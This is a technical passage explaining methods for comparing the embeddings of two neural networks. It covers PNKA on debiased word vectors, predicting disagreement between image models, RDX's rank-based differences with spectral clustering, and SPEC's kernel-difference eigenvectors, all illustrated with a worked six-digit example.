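Kolling and colleagues used PNKA to compare GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, with three versions designed to contain less gender bias. GN-GloVe moves gender information into a few separate dimensions. GP-GloVe is meant to remove stereotypes while keeping legitimate gender information, and the third version applies that treatment to GN-GloVe.

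A common test for such methods contains three types of word pair: pairs that differ in gender by definition (such as "waiter" and "waitress"), stereotyped pairs ("doctor" and "nurse"), and neutral pairs ("dog" and "cat"). GN-GloVe and the combined version did much better on this test than the original GloVe, but GP-GloVe did only slightly better.

According to PNKA, the words that changed most in all three versions were those with a gender by definition, such as "waitress". If the methods had worked as intended, these words should have stayed much as they were, and the stereotyped words should have changed most.

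PNKA could not show how those words had changed, so Kolling and colleagues measured how far each word extended along the direction from "she" to "he". GN-GloVe and the combined version had mainly strengthened the gender information in words that are gendered by definition, and had done much less to weaken it in stereotyped words. That made the two types of pair easier to tell apart, which would explain why the test results improved although stereotypes were not greatly reduced.

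A revised version of the paper, *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2025), extends the analysis to tables of data about people. Group fairness methods, which aim to treat groups such as men and women similarly, mostly changed the embeddings of a small subset of people. Individual fairness methods, which aim to treat similar people similarly, changed nearly everyone's. A large change to a few embeddings and a small change to all of them can produce the same average, and the difference matters to anyone auditing a system.

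### Predicting disagreement from one model

All of these scores require embeddings from both models. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether one model's embedding of an image is enough to predict how much other models will disagree about it.

They began with three image models: CLIP, trained on images paired with text; DINOv2, trained on images without labels; and a vision transformer trained on labelled images. They chose one as the anchor. For each image, they found the 50 nearest neighbours in every model by cosine similarity, calculated the overlap between the anchor and each of the other models, and averaged the results. The candidates for neighbours were the 1,281,167 training images of ImageNet. Its 1,000 classes have nearly 1,300 images each on average, so all 50 neighbours can easily come from the same class.

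They then trained a small network to predict this average from the anchor's embedding alone. On 100,000 test images, the correlation between predicted and measured overlap was between 0.71 and 0.75, depending on which model was the anchor. When they added three more models and used each of the six as the anchor in turn, the correlation ranged from 0.70 to 0.77. Correlations in that range mean the predictions account for roughly half to three fifths of the variation in overlap between images.

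The result held when the researchers changed the comparison models or used between two and five of them, but it depended on the predictor. A plain two-layer network reached only 0.49 to 0.54, so the information is in the embedding but isn't especially easy to extract.

The anchor's own neighbours form part of the score that the network has to predict. To test whether this matters, Ma and colleagues used CLIP's embeddings to predict the overlap among three other models, leaving CLIP out of the target. The correlation dropped considerably, to 0.58, but this still suggests that models tend to disagree on some images, whichever models are compared. They leave the reason to future work. Similar images lie close together in CLIP, so the network may simply learn which types of image tend to have low overlap.

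#### New kinds of image

A predictor is most useful on images unlike those it was trained on, and there it is less reliable. Ma and colleagues kept the CLIP predictor and the ImageNet reference images fixed and changed only the test images:

| Test images | Correlation between predicted and measured overlap |
|---|---|
| ImageNet test set | 0.74 |
| ImageNet-V2, newly collected photos of the same classes | 0.71 to 0.72 |
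| ImageNet-R, artistic and other renditions | 0.51 |
| Nine other data sets | 0.41 (satellite images) to 0.66 (aircraft) |
| ImageNet with the mildest added noise | 0.73 |
| ImageNet with the strongest added noise | 0.39 |

The prediction still works on a new sample of similar photos and under moderate noise. It is much weaker for satellite images and very noisy images, where a warning about unreliable embeddings would be especially useful. Anyone using it on a new kind of image should first measure the true overlap on a sample.

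#### The link to classification errors

Disagreement between models is also related to mistakes. Ma and colleagues trained a linear probe on each of the three original models. In a set of 10,000 images, all three probes were right for 68.3% of images with an overlap of at least 0.40, but for only 24.1% of images with an overlap below 0.10.

The connection is much weaker across the whole range of scores. On nine other data sets, the researchers compared disagreement (1 minus the overlap) with the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities) of a probe trained on CLIP. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation based on pairs of images, averaged 0.18. Ignoring ties, this means that the image with the lower overlap in a pair has the larger error about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

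The predicted overlap did slightly better than the measured one, with an average τ of 0.21. Ma and colleagues suggest that training filters out some of the noise in the measurements. The predictor may also pick up how difficult an image is for CLIP, since both it and the probe work from CLIP's embeddings. In either case, low overlap is a reasonable way to choose images for inspection, but it doesn't reliably show whether a particular label is wrong.

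Predicting the overlap is faster and takes less storage than measuring it. Once the embeddings are available, measuring took at least 20.5 milliseconds per image and about 10 gigabytes of stored reference data, while predicting took 5.3 milliseconds and 5 megabytes. Building the training scores still requires all the models and a large reference set, though not necessarily the full one. With 500,000 reference images, the predictor kept 90.6% of the correlation it achieved with all 1.28 million, and with 100,000 it kept 82.3%.

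### What a low score leaves open

A low score means that an item has moved relative to its neighbours, but the item itself may not be the one that moved. In the example, 3a is at position 0 in both P and Q, but it scores 0 at k = 1 because 3b has left and 5a has taken its place.

The score also doesn't show which neighbours left or arrived. Suppose another model, S, has 3a at 0, 5b at 1, 3b at 5 and 5a at 6.5, with the 0s where they were. Compared with P at k = 1, S gets the same six scores as Q: 0 for each 3 and 5, and 1 for each 0. But Q pairs 3a with 5a and 3b with 5b, while S pairs 3a with 5b and 3b with 5a.

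Neighbour lists like those in the Embedding Comparator show how one item's neighbours differ between models, as they did for "bore", but they become impractical when many items change. For the 710 low-scoring CIFAR-10 images, lists of 50 neighbours would contain 35,500 entries per model, and a reader would still have to work out which images had moved together. Measuring how much closer each pair of items is in one model than in the other provides that information.

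## Finding the groups from neighbour ranks

Representational Difference Explanations (RDX), a method Kondapaneni and colleagues published at NeurIPS 2025, finds which items move together by comparing two models one pair of items at a time. It gives each pair a number that is large if the two items are close together in the first model and far apart in the second. It then looks for sets of items connected by large numbers, which are the one-model groups. RDX needs both models' embeddings of the same items, but no labels or training.

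### From distances to ranks

RDX replaces every Euclidean distance in each model's matrix with a neighbour rank, which removes differences in scale but loses the size of the distances.

*The topology and geometry of neural representations* (Lin and Kriegeskorte, 2024) describes a similar trade-off for brain data. Exact distances can reflect measurement noise and peculiarities of individual brains that are unrelated to what the brain computes. Recording only which items are neighbours may be more robust, but it may leave out too much. Ranks lie between the two, because they keep the order of all the neighbours but not the gaps between them.

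### Why a small rank counts for more

Subtracting one table of ranks from the other treats near and distant pairs alike. Suppose that, among the neighbours of item i, item j has rank 500 in the first model and 600 in the second, while item k has rank 1 in the first and 101 in the second. Both ranks change by 100, but j is not close to i in either model, whereas k is i's nearest neighbour in the first and has 100 other items ahead of it in the second. The change in k's rank is much more likely to mean that the models treat i and k differently.

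Kondapaneni and colleagues therefore divide the change by the smaller of the two ranks. If r_A and r_B are the ranks of j from i in models A and B, the entry for that pair in the difference matrix is

G = tanh(γ(r_A − r_B) / min(r_A, r_B)).

G is negative when the pair is closer in A, positive when it is closer in B, and zero when the rank is the same in both. Before γ and tanh are applied, the fraction is −100/1 = −100 for item k and −100/500 = −0.2 for item j.

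When r_A is the smaller rank, the fraction equals −(r_B/r_A − 1), so the result depends only on the ratio of the larger rank to the smaller. Distant pairs can therefore hardly ever produce a strong difference. Among 5,000 items the highest possible rank is 4,999, so the ratio is at most 5 when the smaller rank is 1,000, but it can reach 4,999 when one item is the other's nearest neighbour.

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Without it, a neighbour that fell from rank 1 to rank 4,999 would count fifty times as much as one that fell from 1 to 101, although both have stopped being neighbours. The setting γ controls how soon the values level off. With γ = 0.1, a nearest neighbour that falls to rank 11 gets −0.76, one that falls to rank 21 gets −0.96, and item k gets −1 to several decimal places. Item j gets −0.02.

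### From differences to affinities

Clustering methods for graphs need weights that are not negative and that are larger for items that belong together. In the difference matrix, the pairs of interest have negative entries. RDX converts each entry into an affinity,

F = exp(−βG),

where β sets the contrast. With β = 5, the affinity is about 148 when G is −1, exactly 1 when G is 0, and 0.007 when G is 1. Item k therefore has an affinity of 148 with i, and item j has 1.1.

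Ranks aren't symmetric, so the affinity from i to j can differ from the affinity from j to i, and RDX averages the two. At β = 5 the larger value dominates this average. For example, affinities of 148 and 1 average to about 75, so a pair can score highly even when the change appears in only one item's ranking of the other.

The digits 3a and 3b illustrate the calculation, with P as model A, Q as model B, and γ and β set to 1 for simplicity. Among 3a's neighbours, 3b ranks 1st in P and 2nd in Q. The fraction is (1 − 2)/1 = −1, its tanh is −0.76, and the affinity is exp(0.76) = 2.14. Among 3b's neighbours, 3a ranks 1st in P and 3rd in Q, which gives a fraction of −2, a tanh of −0.96 and an affinity of 2.62. The average affinity for the pair is 2.38.

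| Pair | Ranks from the first item (P, Q) | Ranks from the second item (P, Q) | Affinity, P against Q | Affinity, Q against P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3a–3b | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2.38 | 0.42 |
| 5a–5b | 1, 3 | 1, 2 | 2.38 | 0.42 |
| 3a–5a | 2, 1 | 3, 1 | 0.42 | 2.38 |
| 3b–5b | 3, 1 | 2, 1 | 0.42 | 2.38 |
| 3a–5b | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3b–5a | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0a–0b | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5a–0a | 4, 4 | 3, 4 | 1.19 | 0.86 |
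| 5a–0b | 5, 5 | 3, 4 | 1.19 | 0.86 |
| 3b–0a | 4, 4 | 4, 3 | 0.86 | 1.19 |
| 3b–0b | 5, 5 | 4, 3 | 0.86 | 1.19 |

The other four pairs join 3a or 5b to a 0. Their ranks are the same in both models, so their affinity is 1.

Simply subtracting distances could not separate the change in 3a–3b from the changes between 3b and the 0s. Here the pairs with a 0 stay close to 1, while the two pairs that exist only in P are at 2.38.

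### Cutting the graph into groups

With six items, a reader can pick out the high affinities by eye. For thousands, RDX uses spectral clustering, which treats items as points and affinities as the weights of the lines joining them. In a good grouping, the lines between groups have little total weight.

Minimising the total weight of the cut lines often separates a single point from the rest, because a single point has few lines. *DiSC* (Sristi, Mishne and Jaffe, 2022) describes one remedy, the ratio cut, which multiplies the weight of the cut lines by 1/|α| + 1/|β|, where |α| and |β| are the numbers of points on the two sides. This factor is large when one side has a single point.

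The normalized cut, the version behind RDX, corrects for the weight of each group instead of its number of items. For each group C, let cut(C) be the weight of the lines that leave the group, and let vol(C) be the sum of the weights at each of its members. The lines inside the group count twice in vol(C), once from each end. The cost of a division is

Σ cut(C) / vol(C),

added up over the groups. A group is cheap if most of its weight stays inside.

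In the comparison of P against Q, the weights of the two 3s add up to 11.34. The line between them accounts for 2 × 2.38 = 4.76 of this, and the remaining 6.57 leaves the group, which is a fraction of 6.57/11.34 = 0.58. The fraction is 0.60 for the 5s and 0.80 for the 0s, which makes 1.98 in total. This is the lowest total among the 90 ways to divide six items into three groups. The next lowest, 2.04, comes from putting one of the 0s with the 5s and leaving the other on its own.

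Checking every possible division of thousands of items is impossible. Spectral clustering solves an easier problem by letting each item take any number, instead of one of the few fixed values a strict division allows. The best numbers are eigenvectors of a matrix built from the affinities, which standard software can calculate directly. Items with similar numbers go into the same group. NVIDIA's *Spectral Clustering* documentation describes the usual last step, running the simple clustering algorithm k-means on these numbers.

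For the six digits, the first informative eigenvector is about 0.5 for both 3s, about −0.5 for both 5s and close to 0 for both 0s. The next separates the 0s from the rest. Together they give the same three pairs as the exhaustive search, although on larger problems the shortcut doesn't always find the best division.

Spectral clustering also suits RDX because it needs only a table of pairwise similarities, so the items don't have to be vectors. Meila (2016), in *Spectral Clustering*, counts this among the method's main advantages. RDX's affinities come from contrasting two models, so there may be no set of positions that would reproduce them, in which case an algorithm that works only on positions couldn't be used.

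### The cluster that RDX throws away

Two models usually agree about much of the data. Where they agree, G is near 0 and the affinity is near 1, but spectral clustering still assigns those items to clusters. To find m groups, RDX therefore makes m + 1 clusters and discards the one with the lowest mean affinity.

With m = 2, the six digits fall into the three pairs above. The mean affinity is 2.38 for the 3s, 2.38 for the 5s and 1 for the 0s, so the 0s are dropped. This leaves 3a with 3b and 5a with 5b, the two groups that exist only in P.

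This result depends on the choice of m. With m = 1, RDX makes only two clusters. The best-scoring division then separates the 3s from everything else, because the affinity between 5a and the 0s is slightly above 1 and holds the 5s and 0s together. That larger cluster has a mean affinity of 1.29, so RDX would discard it, and the result would lose both the 5s and the 0s.

Kondapaneni and colleagues chose m = 3 for their comparisons of digit networks and m = 5 for all the others, to give people a small number of groups to study. These numbers aren't estimates of how many differences there are between the models. RDX returns m groups even when the models don't differ. If a model were compared with itself, every affinity would be 1 and the division into groups would be arbitrary. Anyone using the method should therefore look at the mean affinity of each group as well as its contents.

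### Choosing nine images to show

A cluster can contain hundreds of images, too many for a person to take in at once, so Kondapaneni and colleagues reduce each cluster to a three-by-three grid. Earlier work on explaining image models used grids of 9 to 25 images for the same purpose.

To choose the images, RDX calculates the k-neighbourhood affinity of every image in the cluster, which is the sum of its k highest affinities with other members. The grid shows the image with the largest sum and the k members that contributed to that sum, so k is 8 for a grid of nine.

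The sum counts only the lines between the central image and its neighbours. Suppose a cluster contains three images, a, b and c, with affinities of 100 for a–b, 90 for a–c and 2 for b–c. With k = 2, image a has the highest sum, 190, so the grid shows all three side by side, although b and c are only weakly linked. Clustering first makes such cases less likely but doesn't rule them out.

The grid also shows the part of the cluster where the models disagree most, which may not be typical of the rest. It doesn't show whether the cluster has ten members or a thousand. Some clusters are too small to fill a grid, as in one of the comparisons on bird photographs. A list of all the members with their affinities is a useful supplement, and RDX has already calculated everything needed to make one.

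### Running the comparison the other way

So far the calculation has found only the groups that exist in P but not in Q. Swapping the two models finds the groups that exist only in Q. The swap changes only the sign of G, because the smaller of the two ranks is the same in either order, so it requires no new distances or ranks.

Among 3a's neighbours, item 5a has rank 2 in P and rank 1 in Q. With Q taken first, the fraction is (1 − 2)/1 = −1 and the affinity is 2.14. Among 5a's neighbours, item 3a goes from rank 3 in P to rank 1 in Q, which gives an affinity of 2.62. The average for 3a–5a is 2.38, and 3b–5b has the same average. The affinities for 3a–3b and 5a–5b drop to 0.42, and 0a–0b stays at 1.

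The new affinity table is the old one with 3b and 5a swapped, so the best division into three groups has the same score and the same form. It pairs 3a with 5a, 3b with 5b, and 0a with 0b. RDX again discards the 0s and returns Q's two mixed pairs.

The procedure has now found all four one-model groups from the two distance matrices, without using labels, positions or images. Someone still has to look at the members to see that Q is the model that mixes classes, since each of its groups contains two kinds of digit and each of P's contains one.

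### Alternatives that Kondapaneni and colleagues tried

Kondapaneni and colleagues tested alternatives for three steps of RDX: two other ways to make distances comparable, another difference function and another way to choose images. They judged the results mainly by the binary success rate, the share of image pairs in the grids that are closer in the grid's own model than in the other model. Every version of RDX outperformed methods that analyse each model separately, so using both models in the calculation seems to matter more than any of these choices.

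#### Plain subtraction

The clearest result is that, in comparisons of digit networks with known differences, the locally biased difference function beat plain subtraction with all three ways of making distances comparable.

The six digits illustrate a possible reason. Subtracting distances gives the same value for 3a–3b and 5a–0a, but dividing that difference by the smaller distance gives −4 for 3a–3b and only −0.27 for 5a–0a.

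#### Dividing by the largest distance

Dividing all of a model's distances by the largest one is a simpler way to remove differences in scale, and it keeps the distances in proportion. With the locally biased function, this method scored about as well as ranks, with slightly more variation between comparisons.

Kondapaneni and colleagues could calculate the success rate from ranks or from these rescaled distances. In a comparison between an ordinary digit network and one trained to treat 5s as 3s, the version of RDX with ranks did well when scored with ranks and worse when scored with rescaled distances. The rescaled version did well on both. But for the groups found only in the ordinary network, all three grids from the rank version showed cleanly grouped 3s, while the rescaled version produced one grid of 3s and two grids unrelated to the known difference. The researchers kept ranks, so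 their decision rests partly on how the pictures looked in a case where they knew what to expect.

Another general reason to use ranks is that a few extreme items can stretch the largest distance, which shrinks all the other rescaled distances. In the copy of P with both 5s moved 1,000 to the right, the largest distance rises from 22 to 1,006.5. The rescaled distance between 3a and 3b becomes about 46 times smaller although neither has moved, while their ranks don't change.

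#### Local scaling

Local scaling divides the distances from an item by the distance to its seventh-nearest neighbour. Earlier research found this useful for clustering within one model because it adjusts to crowded and sparse regions.

Local scaling did not work well between models. When Kondapaneni and colleagues calculated the success rate from locally scaled distances, every method scored almost perfectly in one direction and poorly in the other. This would happen if the scaled distances were generally smaller in one model, because nearly any pair would then look closer there. The researchers concluded that local scaling doesn't make distances comparable across models, though a modified form might.

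#### PageRank

The last alternative replaces clustering with PageRank, the algorithm developed to rank web pages by their links. PageRank scores each item by how strongly it is connected to other well-connected items. The procedure takes the top item and the items with the highest affinity to it as a group, removes them, and repeats with the remaining items until it has enough grids.

PageRank did slightly worse than spectral clustering and took almost six times as long, but it is more convenient in that it produces no leftover cluster to identify and discard.

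### Settings

Kondapaneni and colleagues set β to 5 in every experiment, so their results don't show how much the groups depend on it. They chose γ by trying several values on one comparison from each group of experiments and keeping the value with the highest success rate. This gave γ = 0.05 for sets of 1,000 to 2,000 images and γ = 0.1 for sets of 5,000.

That procedure is hard to reconcile with their own warning against optimising the success rate directly, because two methods with the same rate can produce very different grids. It also gives RDX an advantage on the comparisons used for tuning, though probably a small one, since the search produced only two values of γ.

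The published settings change little for the six digits. With γ = 0.1 and β = 5, the affinity of 3a–3b and 5a–5b falls from 2.38 to 2.16, and that of 3a–5a and 3b–5b rises from 0.42 to 0.49. The settings have a greater effect in large data sets, where ranks can change by hundreds of places and β = 5 allows a few pairs to have more than a hundred times the weight of an ordinary pair.

### Time and memory

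RDX took 32.7 seconds for 5,000 bird images on a desktop computer with one graphics card. Clustering the embeddings with k-means took 9.7 seconds. Training a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks embeddings into recurring features, took 630 seconds.

Memory is the tighter limit, because every table has a row and a column for each item. A table for 5,000 items has 25 million entries and takes up 0.1 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. A table for 50,000 items has 2.5 billion entries and takes up 10 gigabytes. RDX uses several such tables. Kondapaneni and colleagues did not try more than 5,000 items.

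In *Representational Difference Distillation*, Mugisha and Irakiza (2026) avoided the memory problem by calculating RDX's differences one block of rows at a time, without storing the complete table. They did this for all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos in 100 classes. They used the differences in distillation, which trains a small "student" network to imitate a larger "teacher", to steer the training towards images on which the two networks disagree.

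This works because distillation doesn't require clusters. For each image, Mugisha and Irakiza kept only the pairs with the strongest disagreement and a single score, the average of the affinities in both directions over all other images. The score is 2 when the rankings agree completely and higher otherwise. For the six digits, using the RDX formula with γ = β = 1, it is 2.40 for 3b and 5a, 2.24 for 3a and 5b, and 2.04 for the 0s. The difference matrix can therefore also score single items, and this score doesn't require choosing a number of neighbours.

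Processing in blocks saves memory but not much computation. The number of distances still grows with the square of the number of items, and sorting them into ranks adds a little more computation. Mugisha and Irakiza mention comparing each item with a random subset of the others to reduce computation, but they did not time their calculation.

They also changed the formula by adding 1 to the smaller rank before dividing, which halves the fraction for a nearest neighbour. With γ = β = 1, this would lower the affinity of 3a–3b from 2.38 to 1.86. They set β to 0.8, so no affinity could exceed 2.2, compared with 148 in the original. Their settings are therefore a poor guide for finding groups.

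Using RDX to guide the training made little difference to the student's accuracy. The student reached 75.58% with RDX and 75.45% with an established method that draws its contrasting examples at random. Each figure comes from a single training run, and Mugisha and Irakiza regard the two methods as equally good.

Their paper also uses the official code to repeat the RDX comparison of two training stages on the digits 3, 5 and 8. This is a useful check that the code works, but it isn't fully independent, because they work at the same university as two of RDX's authors and thank both for their guidance.

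### Earlier methods

The closest forerunner of RDX came from the analysis of scientific data. Sristi and colleagues wanted to find groups of features that vary together in one condition but not in another. In biology, the features might be genes and the conditions the presence and absence of a disease. The data sets for the two conditions have the same genes as columns, but their rows can be different cells.

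Differential spectral clustering (DiSC) builds one graph of the features for each condition. It then looks for a division that cuts few or weak connections in the first graph but many or strong ones in the second. This excludes groups that are separate in both conditions. In practice, DiSC calculates the main groupings in one condition, removes them from the other, and finds the strongest pattern that remains.

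Sristi and colleagues also analysed when this can succeed. In their simplified model, a community of l + s features in one condition splits into a part of size l and a smaller part of size s in the other. The error in recovering the smaller part has an upper bound with two terms, one proportional to √l/s and the other to √(s/l). Both terms are small only if s is much larger than √l and much smaller than l. With l = 10,000, for example, the smaller part should have well over 100 members but far fewer than 10,000. Kondapaneni and colleagues give no comparable analysis for RDX, so there is no formula for the smallest group RDX can be expected to find.

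DiSC can't compare two neural networks directly because it needs features that correspond across the data sets, and the columns of two embedding tables don't correspond. RDX instead groups the items, which are the same for both models. It also puts the differences into a separate affinity matrix, which any graph clustering algorithm can process.

*Representational Difference Clustering*, a 2025 workshop paper, was the direct predecessor of RDX and also aimed to isolate images that lie close together in one model and far apart in the other. It suggests that, besides checking a new version of a model, people might use such groups to learn from image models, which are approaching or exceeding human performance in fields such as ecology and radiology. Simplified explanations tend to show what experts already know, but removing everything that two models have in common leaves the finer distinctions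 that only one of them makes.

### Properties that come in degrees

RDX defines a concept as a small set of images that one model treats as similar. This makes the result easy to show, but it fits poorly with properties that vary continuously. Kondapaneni and colleagues give the example of roundness. One model might arrange a set of shapes that change gradually from squares into circles by their roundness, while the other arranges them by size. Each shape's neighbours in the first model would have similar roundness, so RDX could find groups of nearly square, half-rounded and nearly circular shapes.

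Each of these groups would reflect a real difference between the models, but the boundaries between them would come from the clustering and the choice of m, not from the model. If the groups form one continuous scale, a person would have to compare the grids to notice, because no single grid would show it. Rerunning the clustering with more groups is one way to check. If the new grids fall between the old ones, the model is probably using a scale rather than separate categories.

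## Finding the groups from kernel matrices

Spectral Pairwise Embedding Comparison (SPEC), like RDX, looks for groups that appear in only one model, but it subtracts similarities instead of comparing ranks. Jalali, Dibaei Nia and Farnia presented it at the machine learning conference ICML in *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings* (2025). Both methods need two models' embeddings of the same items and no labels. SPEC can handle many more items than RDX can, but its results depend on how close two items must be to count as similar.

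### Subtracting the similarities

A kernel is a function that turns two embeddings into a similarity score. SPEC can use cosine similarity or the RBF kernel, which is also known as the Gaussian kernel. Both give every item a similarity of 1 with itself. The scores for all pairs of n items form an n-by-n kernel matrix for each model, K₁ and K₂, and SPEC calculates

D = (K₁ − K₂)/n.

An entry of D is positive if the two items are more similar in the first model and negative if they are more similar in the second.

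The six digits show how this works if we simplify the kernel. Suppose two digits have a similarity of 1 if they form one of the model's close pairs and 0 otherwise. P pairs the digits by class, while Q pairs 3a with 5a and 3b with 5b. Subtracting Q's matrix from P's, before dividing by 6, gives

| | 3a | 3b | 5a | 5b | 0a | 0b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3b | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
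| 5a | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5b | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Reading groups from eigenvectors

An eigenvector of D is a list of numbers, one per item, that keeps its proportions when multiplied by D. The factor by which it grows or shrinks is its eigenvalue. Among all lists v whose squares add up to 1, the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue makes the sum

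Σᵢⱼ Dᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ

as large as possible. Two items that are more similar in the first model add most to this sum if their numbers are large and have the same sign. Two items that are more similar in the second model add to it if their signs are opposite.

For the six digits, the top eigenvector is 0.5 for both 3s, −0.5 for both 5s and 0 for both 0s. Multiplying the first row of the table by this eigenvector gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and dividing by 6 gives 1/6, which is 1/3 of the original 0.5. Each of the other rows also gives 1/3 of its original entry, so the eigenvalue is 1/3.

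The lowest eigenvalue is −1/3. Its eigenvector is 0.5 for 3a and 5a, −0.5 for 3b and 5b, and 0 for the 0s, which gives Q's two mixed pairs. The other four eigenvalues are 0. One calculation therefore finds the groups in both directions, whereas RDX has to cluster twice.

Each of these eigenvectors contains two groups. P's two pairs have opposite signs because Q mixes their members. Jalali and colleagues display the items with the highest entries, which here would be the 3s and not the 5s. An eigenvector's overall sign is arbitrary, so another program might show the 5s instead. It is safer to look at both the highest and the lowest entries and treat them as separate groups.

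### When an eigenvector isolates one group

Jalali and colleagues prove that an eigenvector isolates a group under two conditions. The first is that the group is separate from all other items in the first model. They measure this by summing the squares of the first model's similarities between members and non-members, taking the square root of the sum and dividing by n. The result must be at most a small number ε₁.

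The second condition is that the group's members are only weakly similar to each other in the second model. Specifically, the largest eigenvalue of the submatrix of K₂ for the group's members, divided by n, must be at most ε₂.

If both numbers are small, D nearly splits into two blocks, one for the group and one for everything else. Theorem 1 limits how far the eigenvectors of D can depart from those of the separate blocks. An eigenvector can have much weight on the group only if its eigenvalue is close to one of the group block's eigenvalues, and the same holds for the other block. The total departure over all eigenvectors is at most 4(ε₁² + ε₂).

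Corollary 1 turns this into a guarantee for a single eigenvector. Suppose its eigenvalue is larger than every eigenvalue of the block for the other items, by at least γ. Then the part of the eigenvector that lies outside the group has a length of at most

2√(ε₁² + ε₂)/γ.

The whole eigenvector has length 1, so the guarantee is only informative if this is below 1.

An ideal case shows how large a group must be for the limit to be informative. Suppose the m items in a group have similarity 1 to each other in the first model and 0 in the second, have no similarity to any other item, and the models are otherwise identical. Then ε₁ is 0, ε₂ is 1/n and γ is (m − 1)/n, so the limit is 2√n/(m − 1). With 10,000 items, the limit is below 1 only for groups of more than 201. For a group of 1,001 it is 0.2, so at most 4% of the eigenvector's squared length lies outside the group. The eigenvector actually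 lies entirely within the group, whatever the group's size, so the guarantee is very conservative.

#### When the conditions fail

The 3s in the six-digit example are perfectly separate in P, but there are only two of them, and the 5s form a competing group. The limit for the 3s is 4.9, so it guarantees nothing. The eigenvector does fail to isolate them, since half of its squared length comes from the 5s.

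SPEC can also succeed when the second condition fails. Suppose one model puts m items in one tight group and the other splits them into two tight halves. The second model groups each half strongly, so ε₂ is large. In D, the similarities within each half cancel, but those between the halves remain. If nothing else differs, D has an eigenvector with equal entries for all m items and an eigenvalue of m/(2n), so SPEC finds the whole group.

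When two unrelated groups have the same eigenvalue, any linear combination of their eigenvectors is also an eigenvector, so the software may return a mixture of the two groups. Nearly equal eigenvalues cause a similar problem, because a small change in the data can change how the groups are mixed.

### A smaller matrix with the same eigenvalues

Calculating all the eigenvectors of an n-by-n matrix takes time proportional to n³, so doubling the number of items makes the calculation take eight times as long. SPEC avoids this cubic growth when the similarities between items come from a fixed number of features.

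With cosine similarity, the features are simply the embedding scaled to length 1, and multiplying two items' features and adding up gives their similarity. If Φ₁ and Φ₂ are the tables of features for the two models, with d₁ and d₂ columns, then

D = (Φ₁Φ₁ᵀ − Φ₂Φ₂ᵀ)/n.

This is the product of a matrix with n rows and d₁ + d₂ columns and another with d₁ + d₂ rows and n columns. Reversing the order of multiplication gives a much smaller square matrix,

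Γ = (1/n) × [Φ₁ᵀΦ₁, Φ₁ᵀΦ₂; −Φ₂ᵀΦ₁, −Φ₂ᵀΦ₂],

where the semicolon separates the upper and lower blocks. Reversing a product preserves all eigenvalues other than zero, so Γ has the same ones as D. Multiplying the tables [Φ₁ Φ₂] by an eigenvector of Γ gives the corresponding eigenvector of D, with one entry per item.

The program can build Γ by going through the items one at a time, so it never has to store an n-by-n table. For a fixed number of features, the amount of computation grows in proportion to n.

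#### Random features for the Gaussian kernel

No finite list of features reproduces the Gaussian kernel exactly, so SPEC approximates it with random Fourier features. This established technique draws random vectors ω and computes cos(ω·x) and sin(ω·x) for each embedding x. For each ω, multiplying the matching features of x and y and adding the two products gives cos(ω·(x − y)). The average of these values over many random vectors approaches the Gaussian similarity.

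With m directions per model, Γ has 4m rows. Jalali and colleagues used m = 2,000, so Γ had 8,000 rows and 64 million entries. D would have 14.4 billion entries for the 120,000 images in one of their comparisons.

They prove a limit on the error of this approximation, but it is too loose to show how many features are enough. For 2,000 directions and 95% confidence, it allows an error of about 0.5 for a single eigenvector, while no eigenvalue of D can exceed 1. Their tests on MS-COCO, a collection of photos of everyday scenes, are more useful. The groups contained inconsistencies with 3,000 features or fewer, but not with 6,000. The main experiments used 2,000 features, which is a reason for caution about their results.

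The calculation takes longer with more features. The direct method took 13 seconds with 1,000 features and 72 seconds with 4,000, and became impractical above 5,000. Converting the problem to a symmetric matrix first kept the time manageable, at 85 seconds for 10,000 features.

### How the bandwidth changes the groups

Each digit in the simplified example was either similar to another or not. A real Gaussian kernel requires a bandwidth σ, and the original positions of the six digits show how much depends on it. These are the top eigenvectors for P against Q:

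| σ | Eigenvalue | 3a | 3b | 5a | 5b | 0a | 0b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.7 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| 13.5 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.21 | −0.48 | −0.44 |

With σ = 2.7, the value used for CKA earlier, the result is almost the same as in the simplified case. With σ = 0.5, item 5b nearly disappears because the 5s are 1.5 apart in P, which is now too far to count as similar, while the 3s are only 1 apart.

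With σ = 13.5, the median distance, the lowest entries are for 5a paired with each of the two 0s. This would suggest that P groups 5a with the 0s, although they are at least 15 apart in P. The entries are low because the distances are even larger in Q, at 19 and 21, and the kernel is wide enough for that change to affect the result. Such changes have little effect on RDX because it divides by the smaller rank.

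Jalali and colleagues choose bandwidths that bring the largest eigenvalues of the two kernel matrices to within 0.01 of each other. This prevents one model from dominating just because its distances are smaller. But the rule doesn't determine how wide the kernels should be. Q's positions are P's with two digits swapped, so at any shared bandwidth their kernel matrices have the same eigenvalues, and all three rows of the table satisfy the rule. It therefore makes sense to try several bandwidths and trust the groups that persist across them.

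### CLIP against DINOv2

Jalali and colleagues mainly compared CLIP, which was trained on text as well as images, with DINOv2. In the most informative test, they added written labels to photos from ten ImageNet classes, and the labels named things other than what the photos showed. Earlier work had shown that such writing affects CLIP more than the picture does. SPEC's top four groups for CLIP followed the written labels, and those for DINOv2 followed the visual content.

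On photos of different dog breeds, DINOv2's groups mostly corresponded to breed and CLIP's to posture. One CLIP group consisted of standing dogs of several breeds. On 70,000 portraits, CLIP was better at grouping children, while DINOv2 was better at grouping pictures where a second person was only partly visible.

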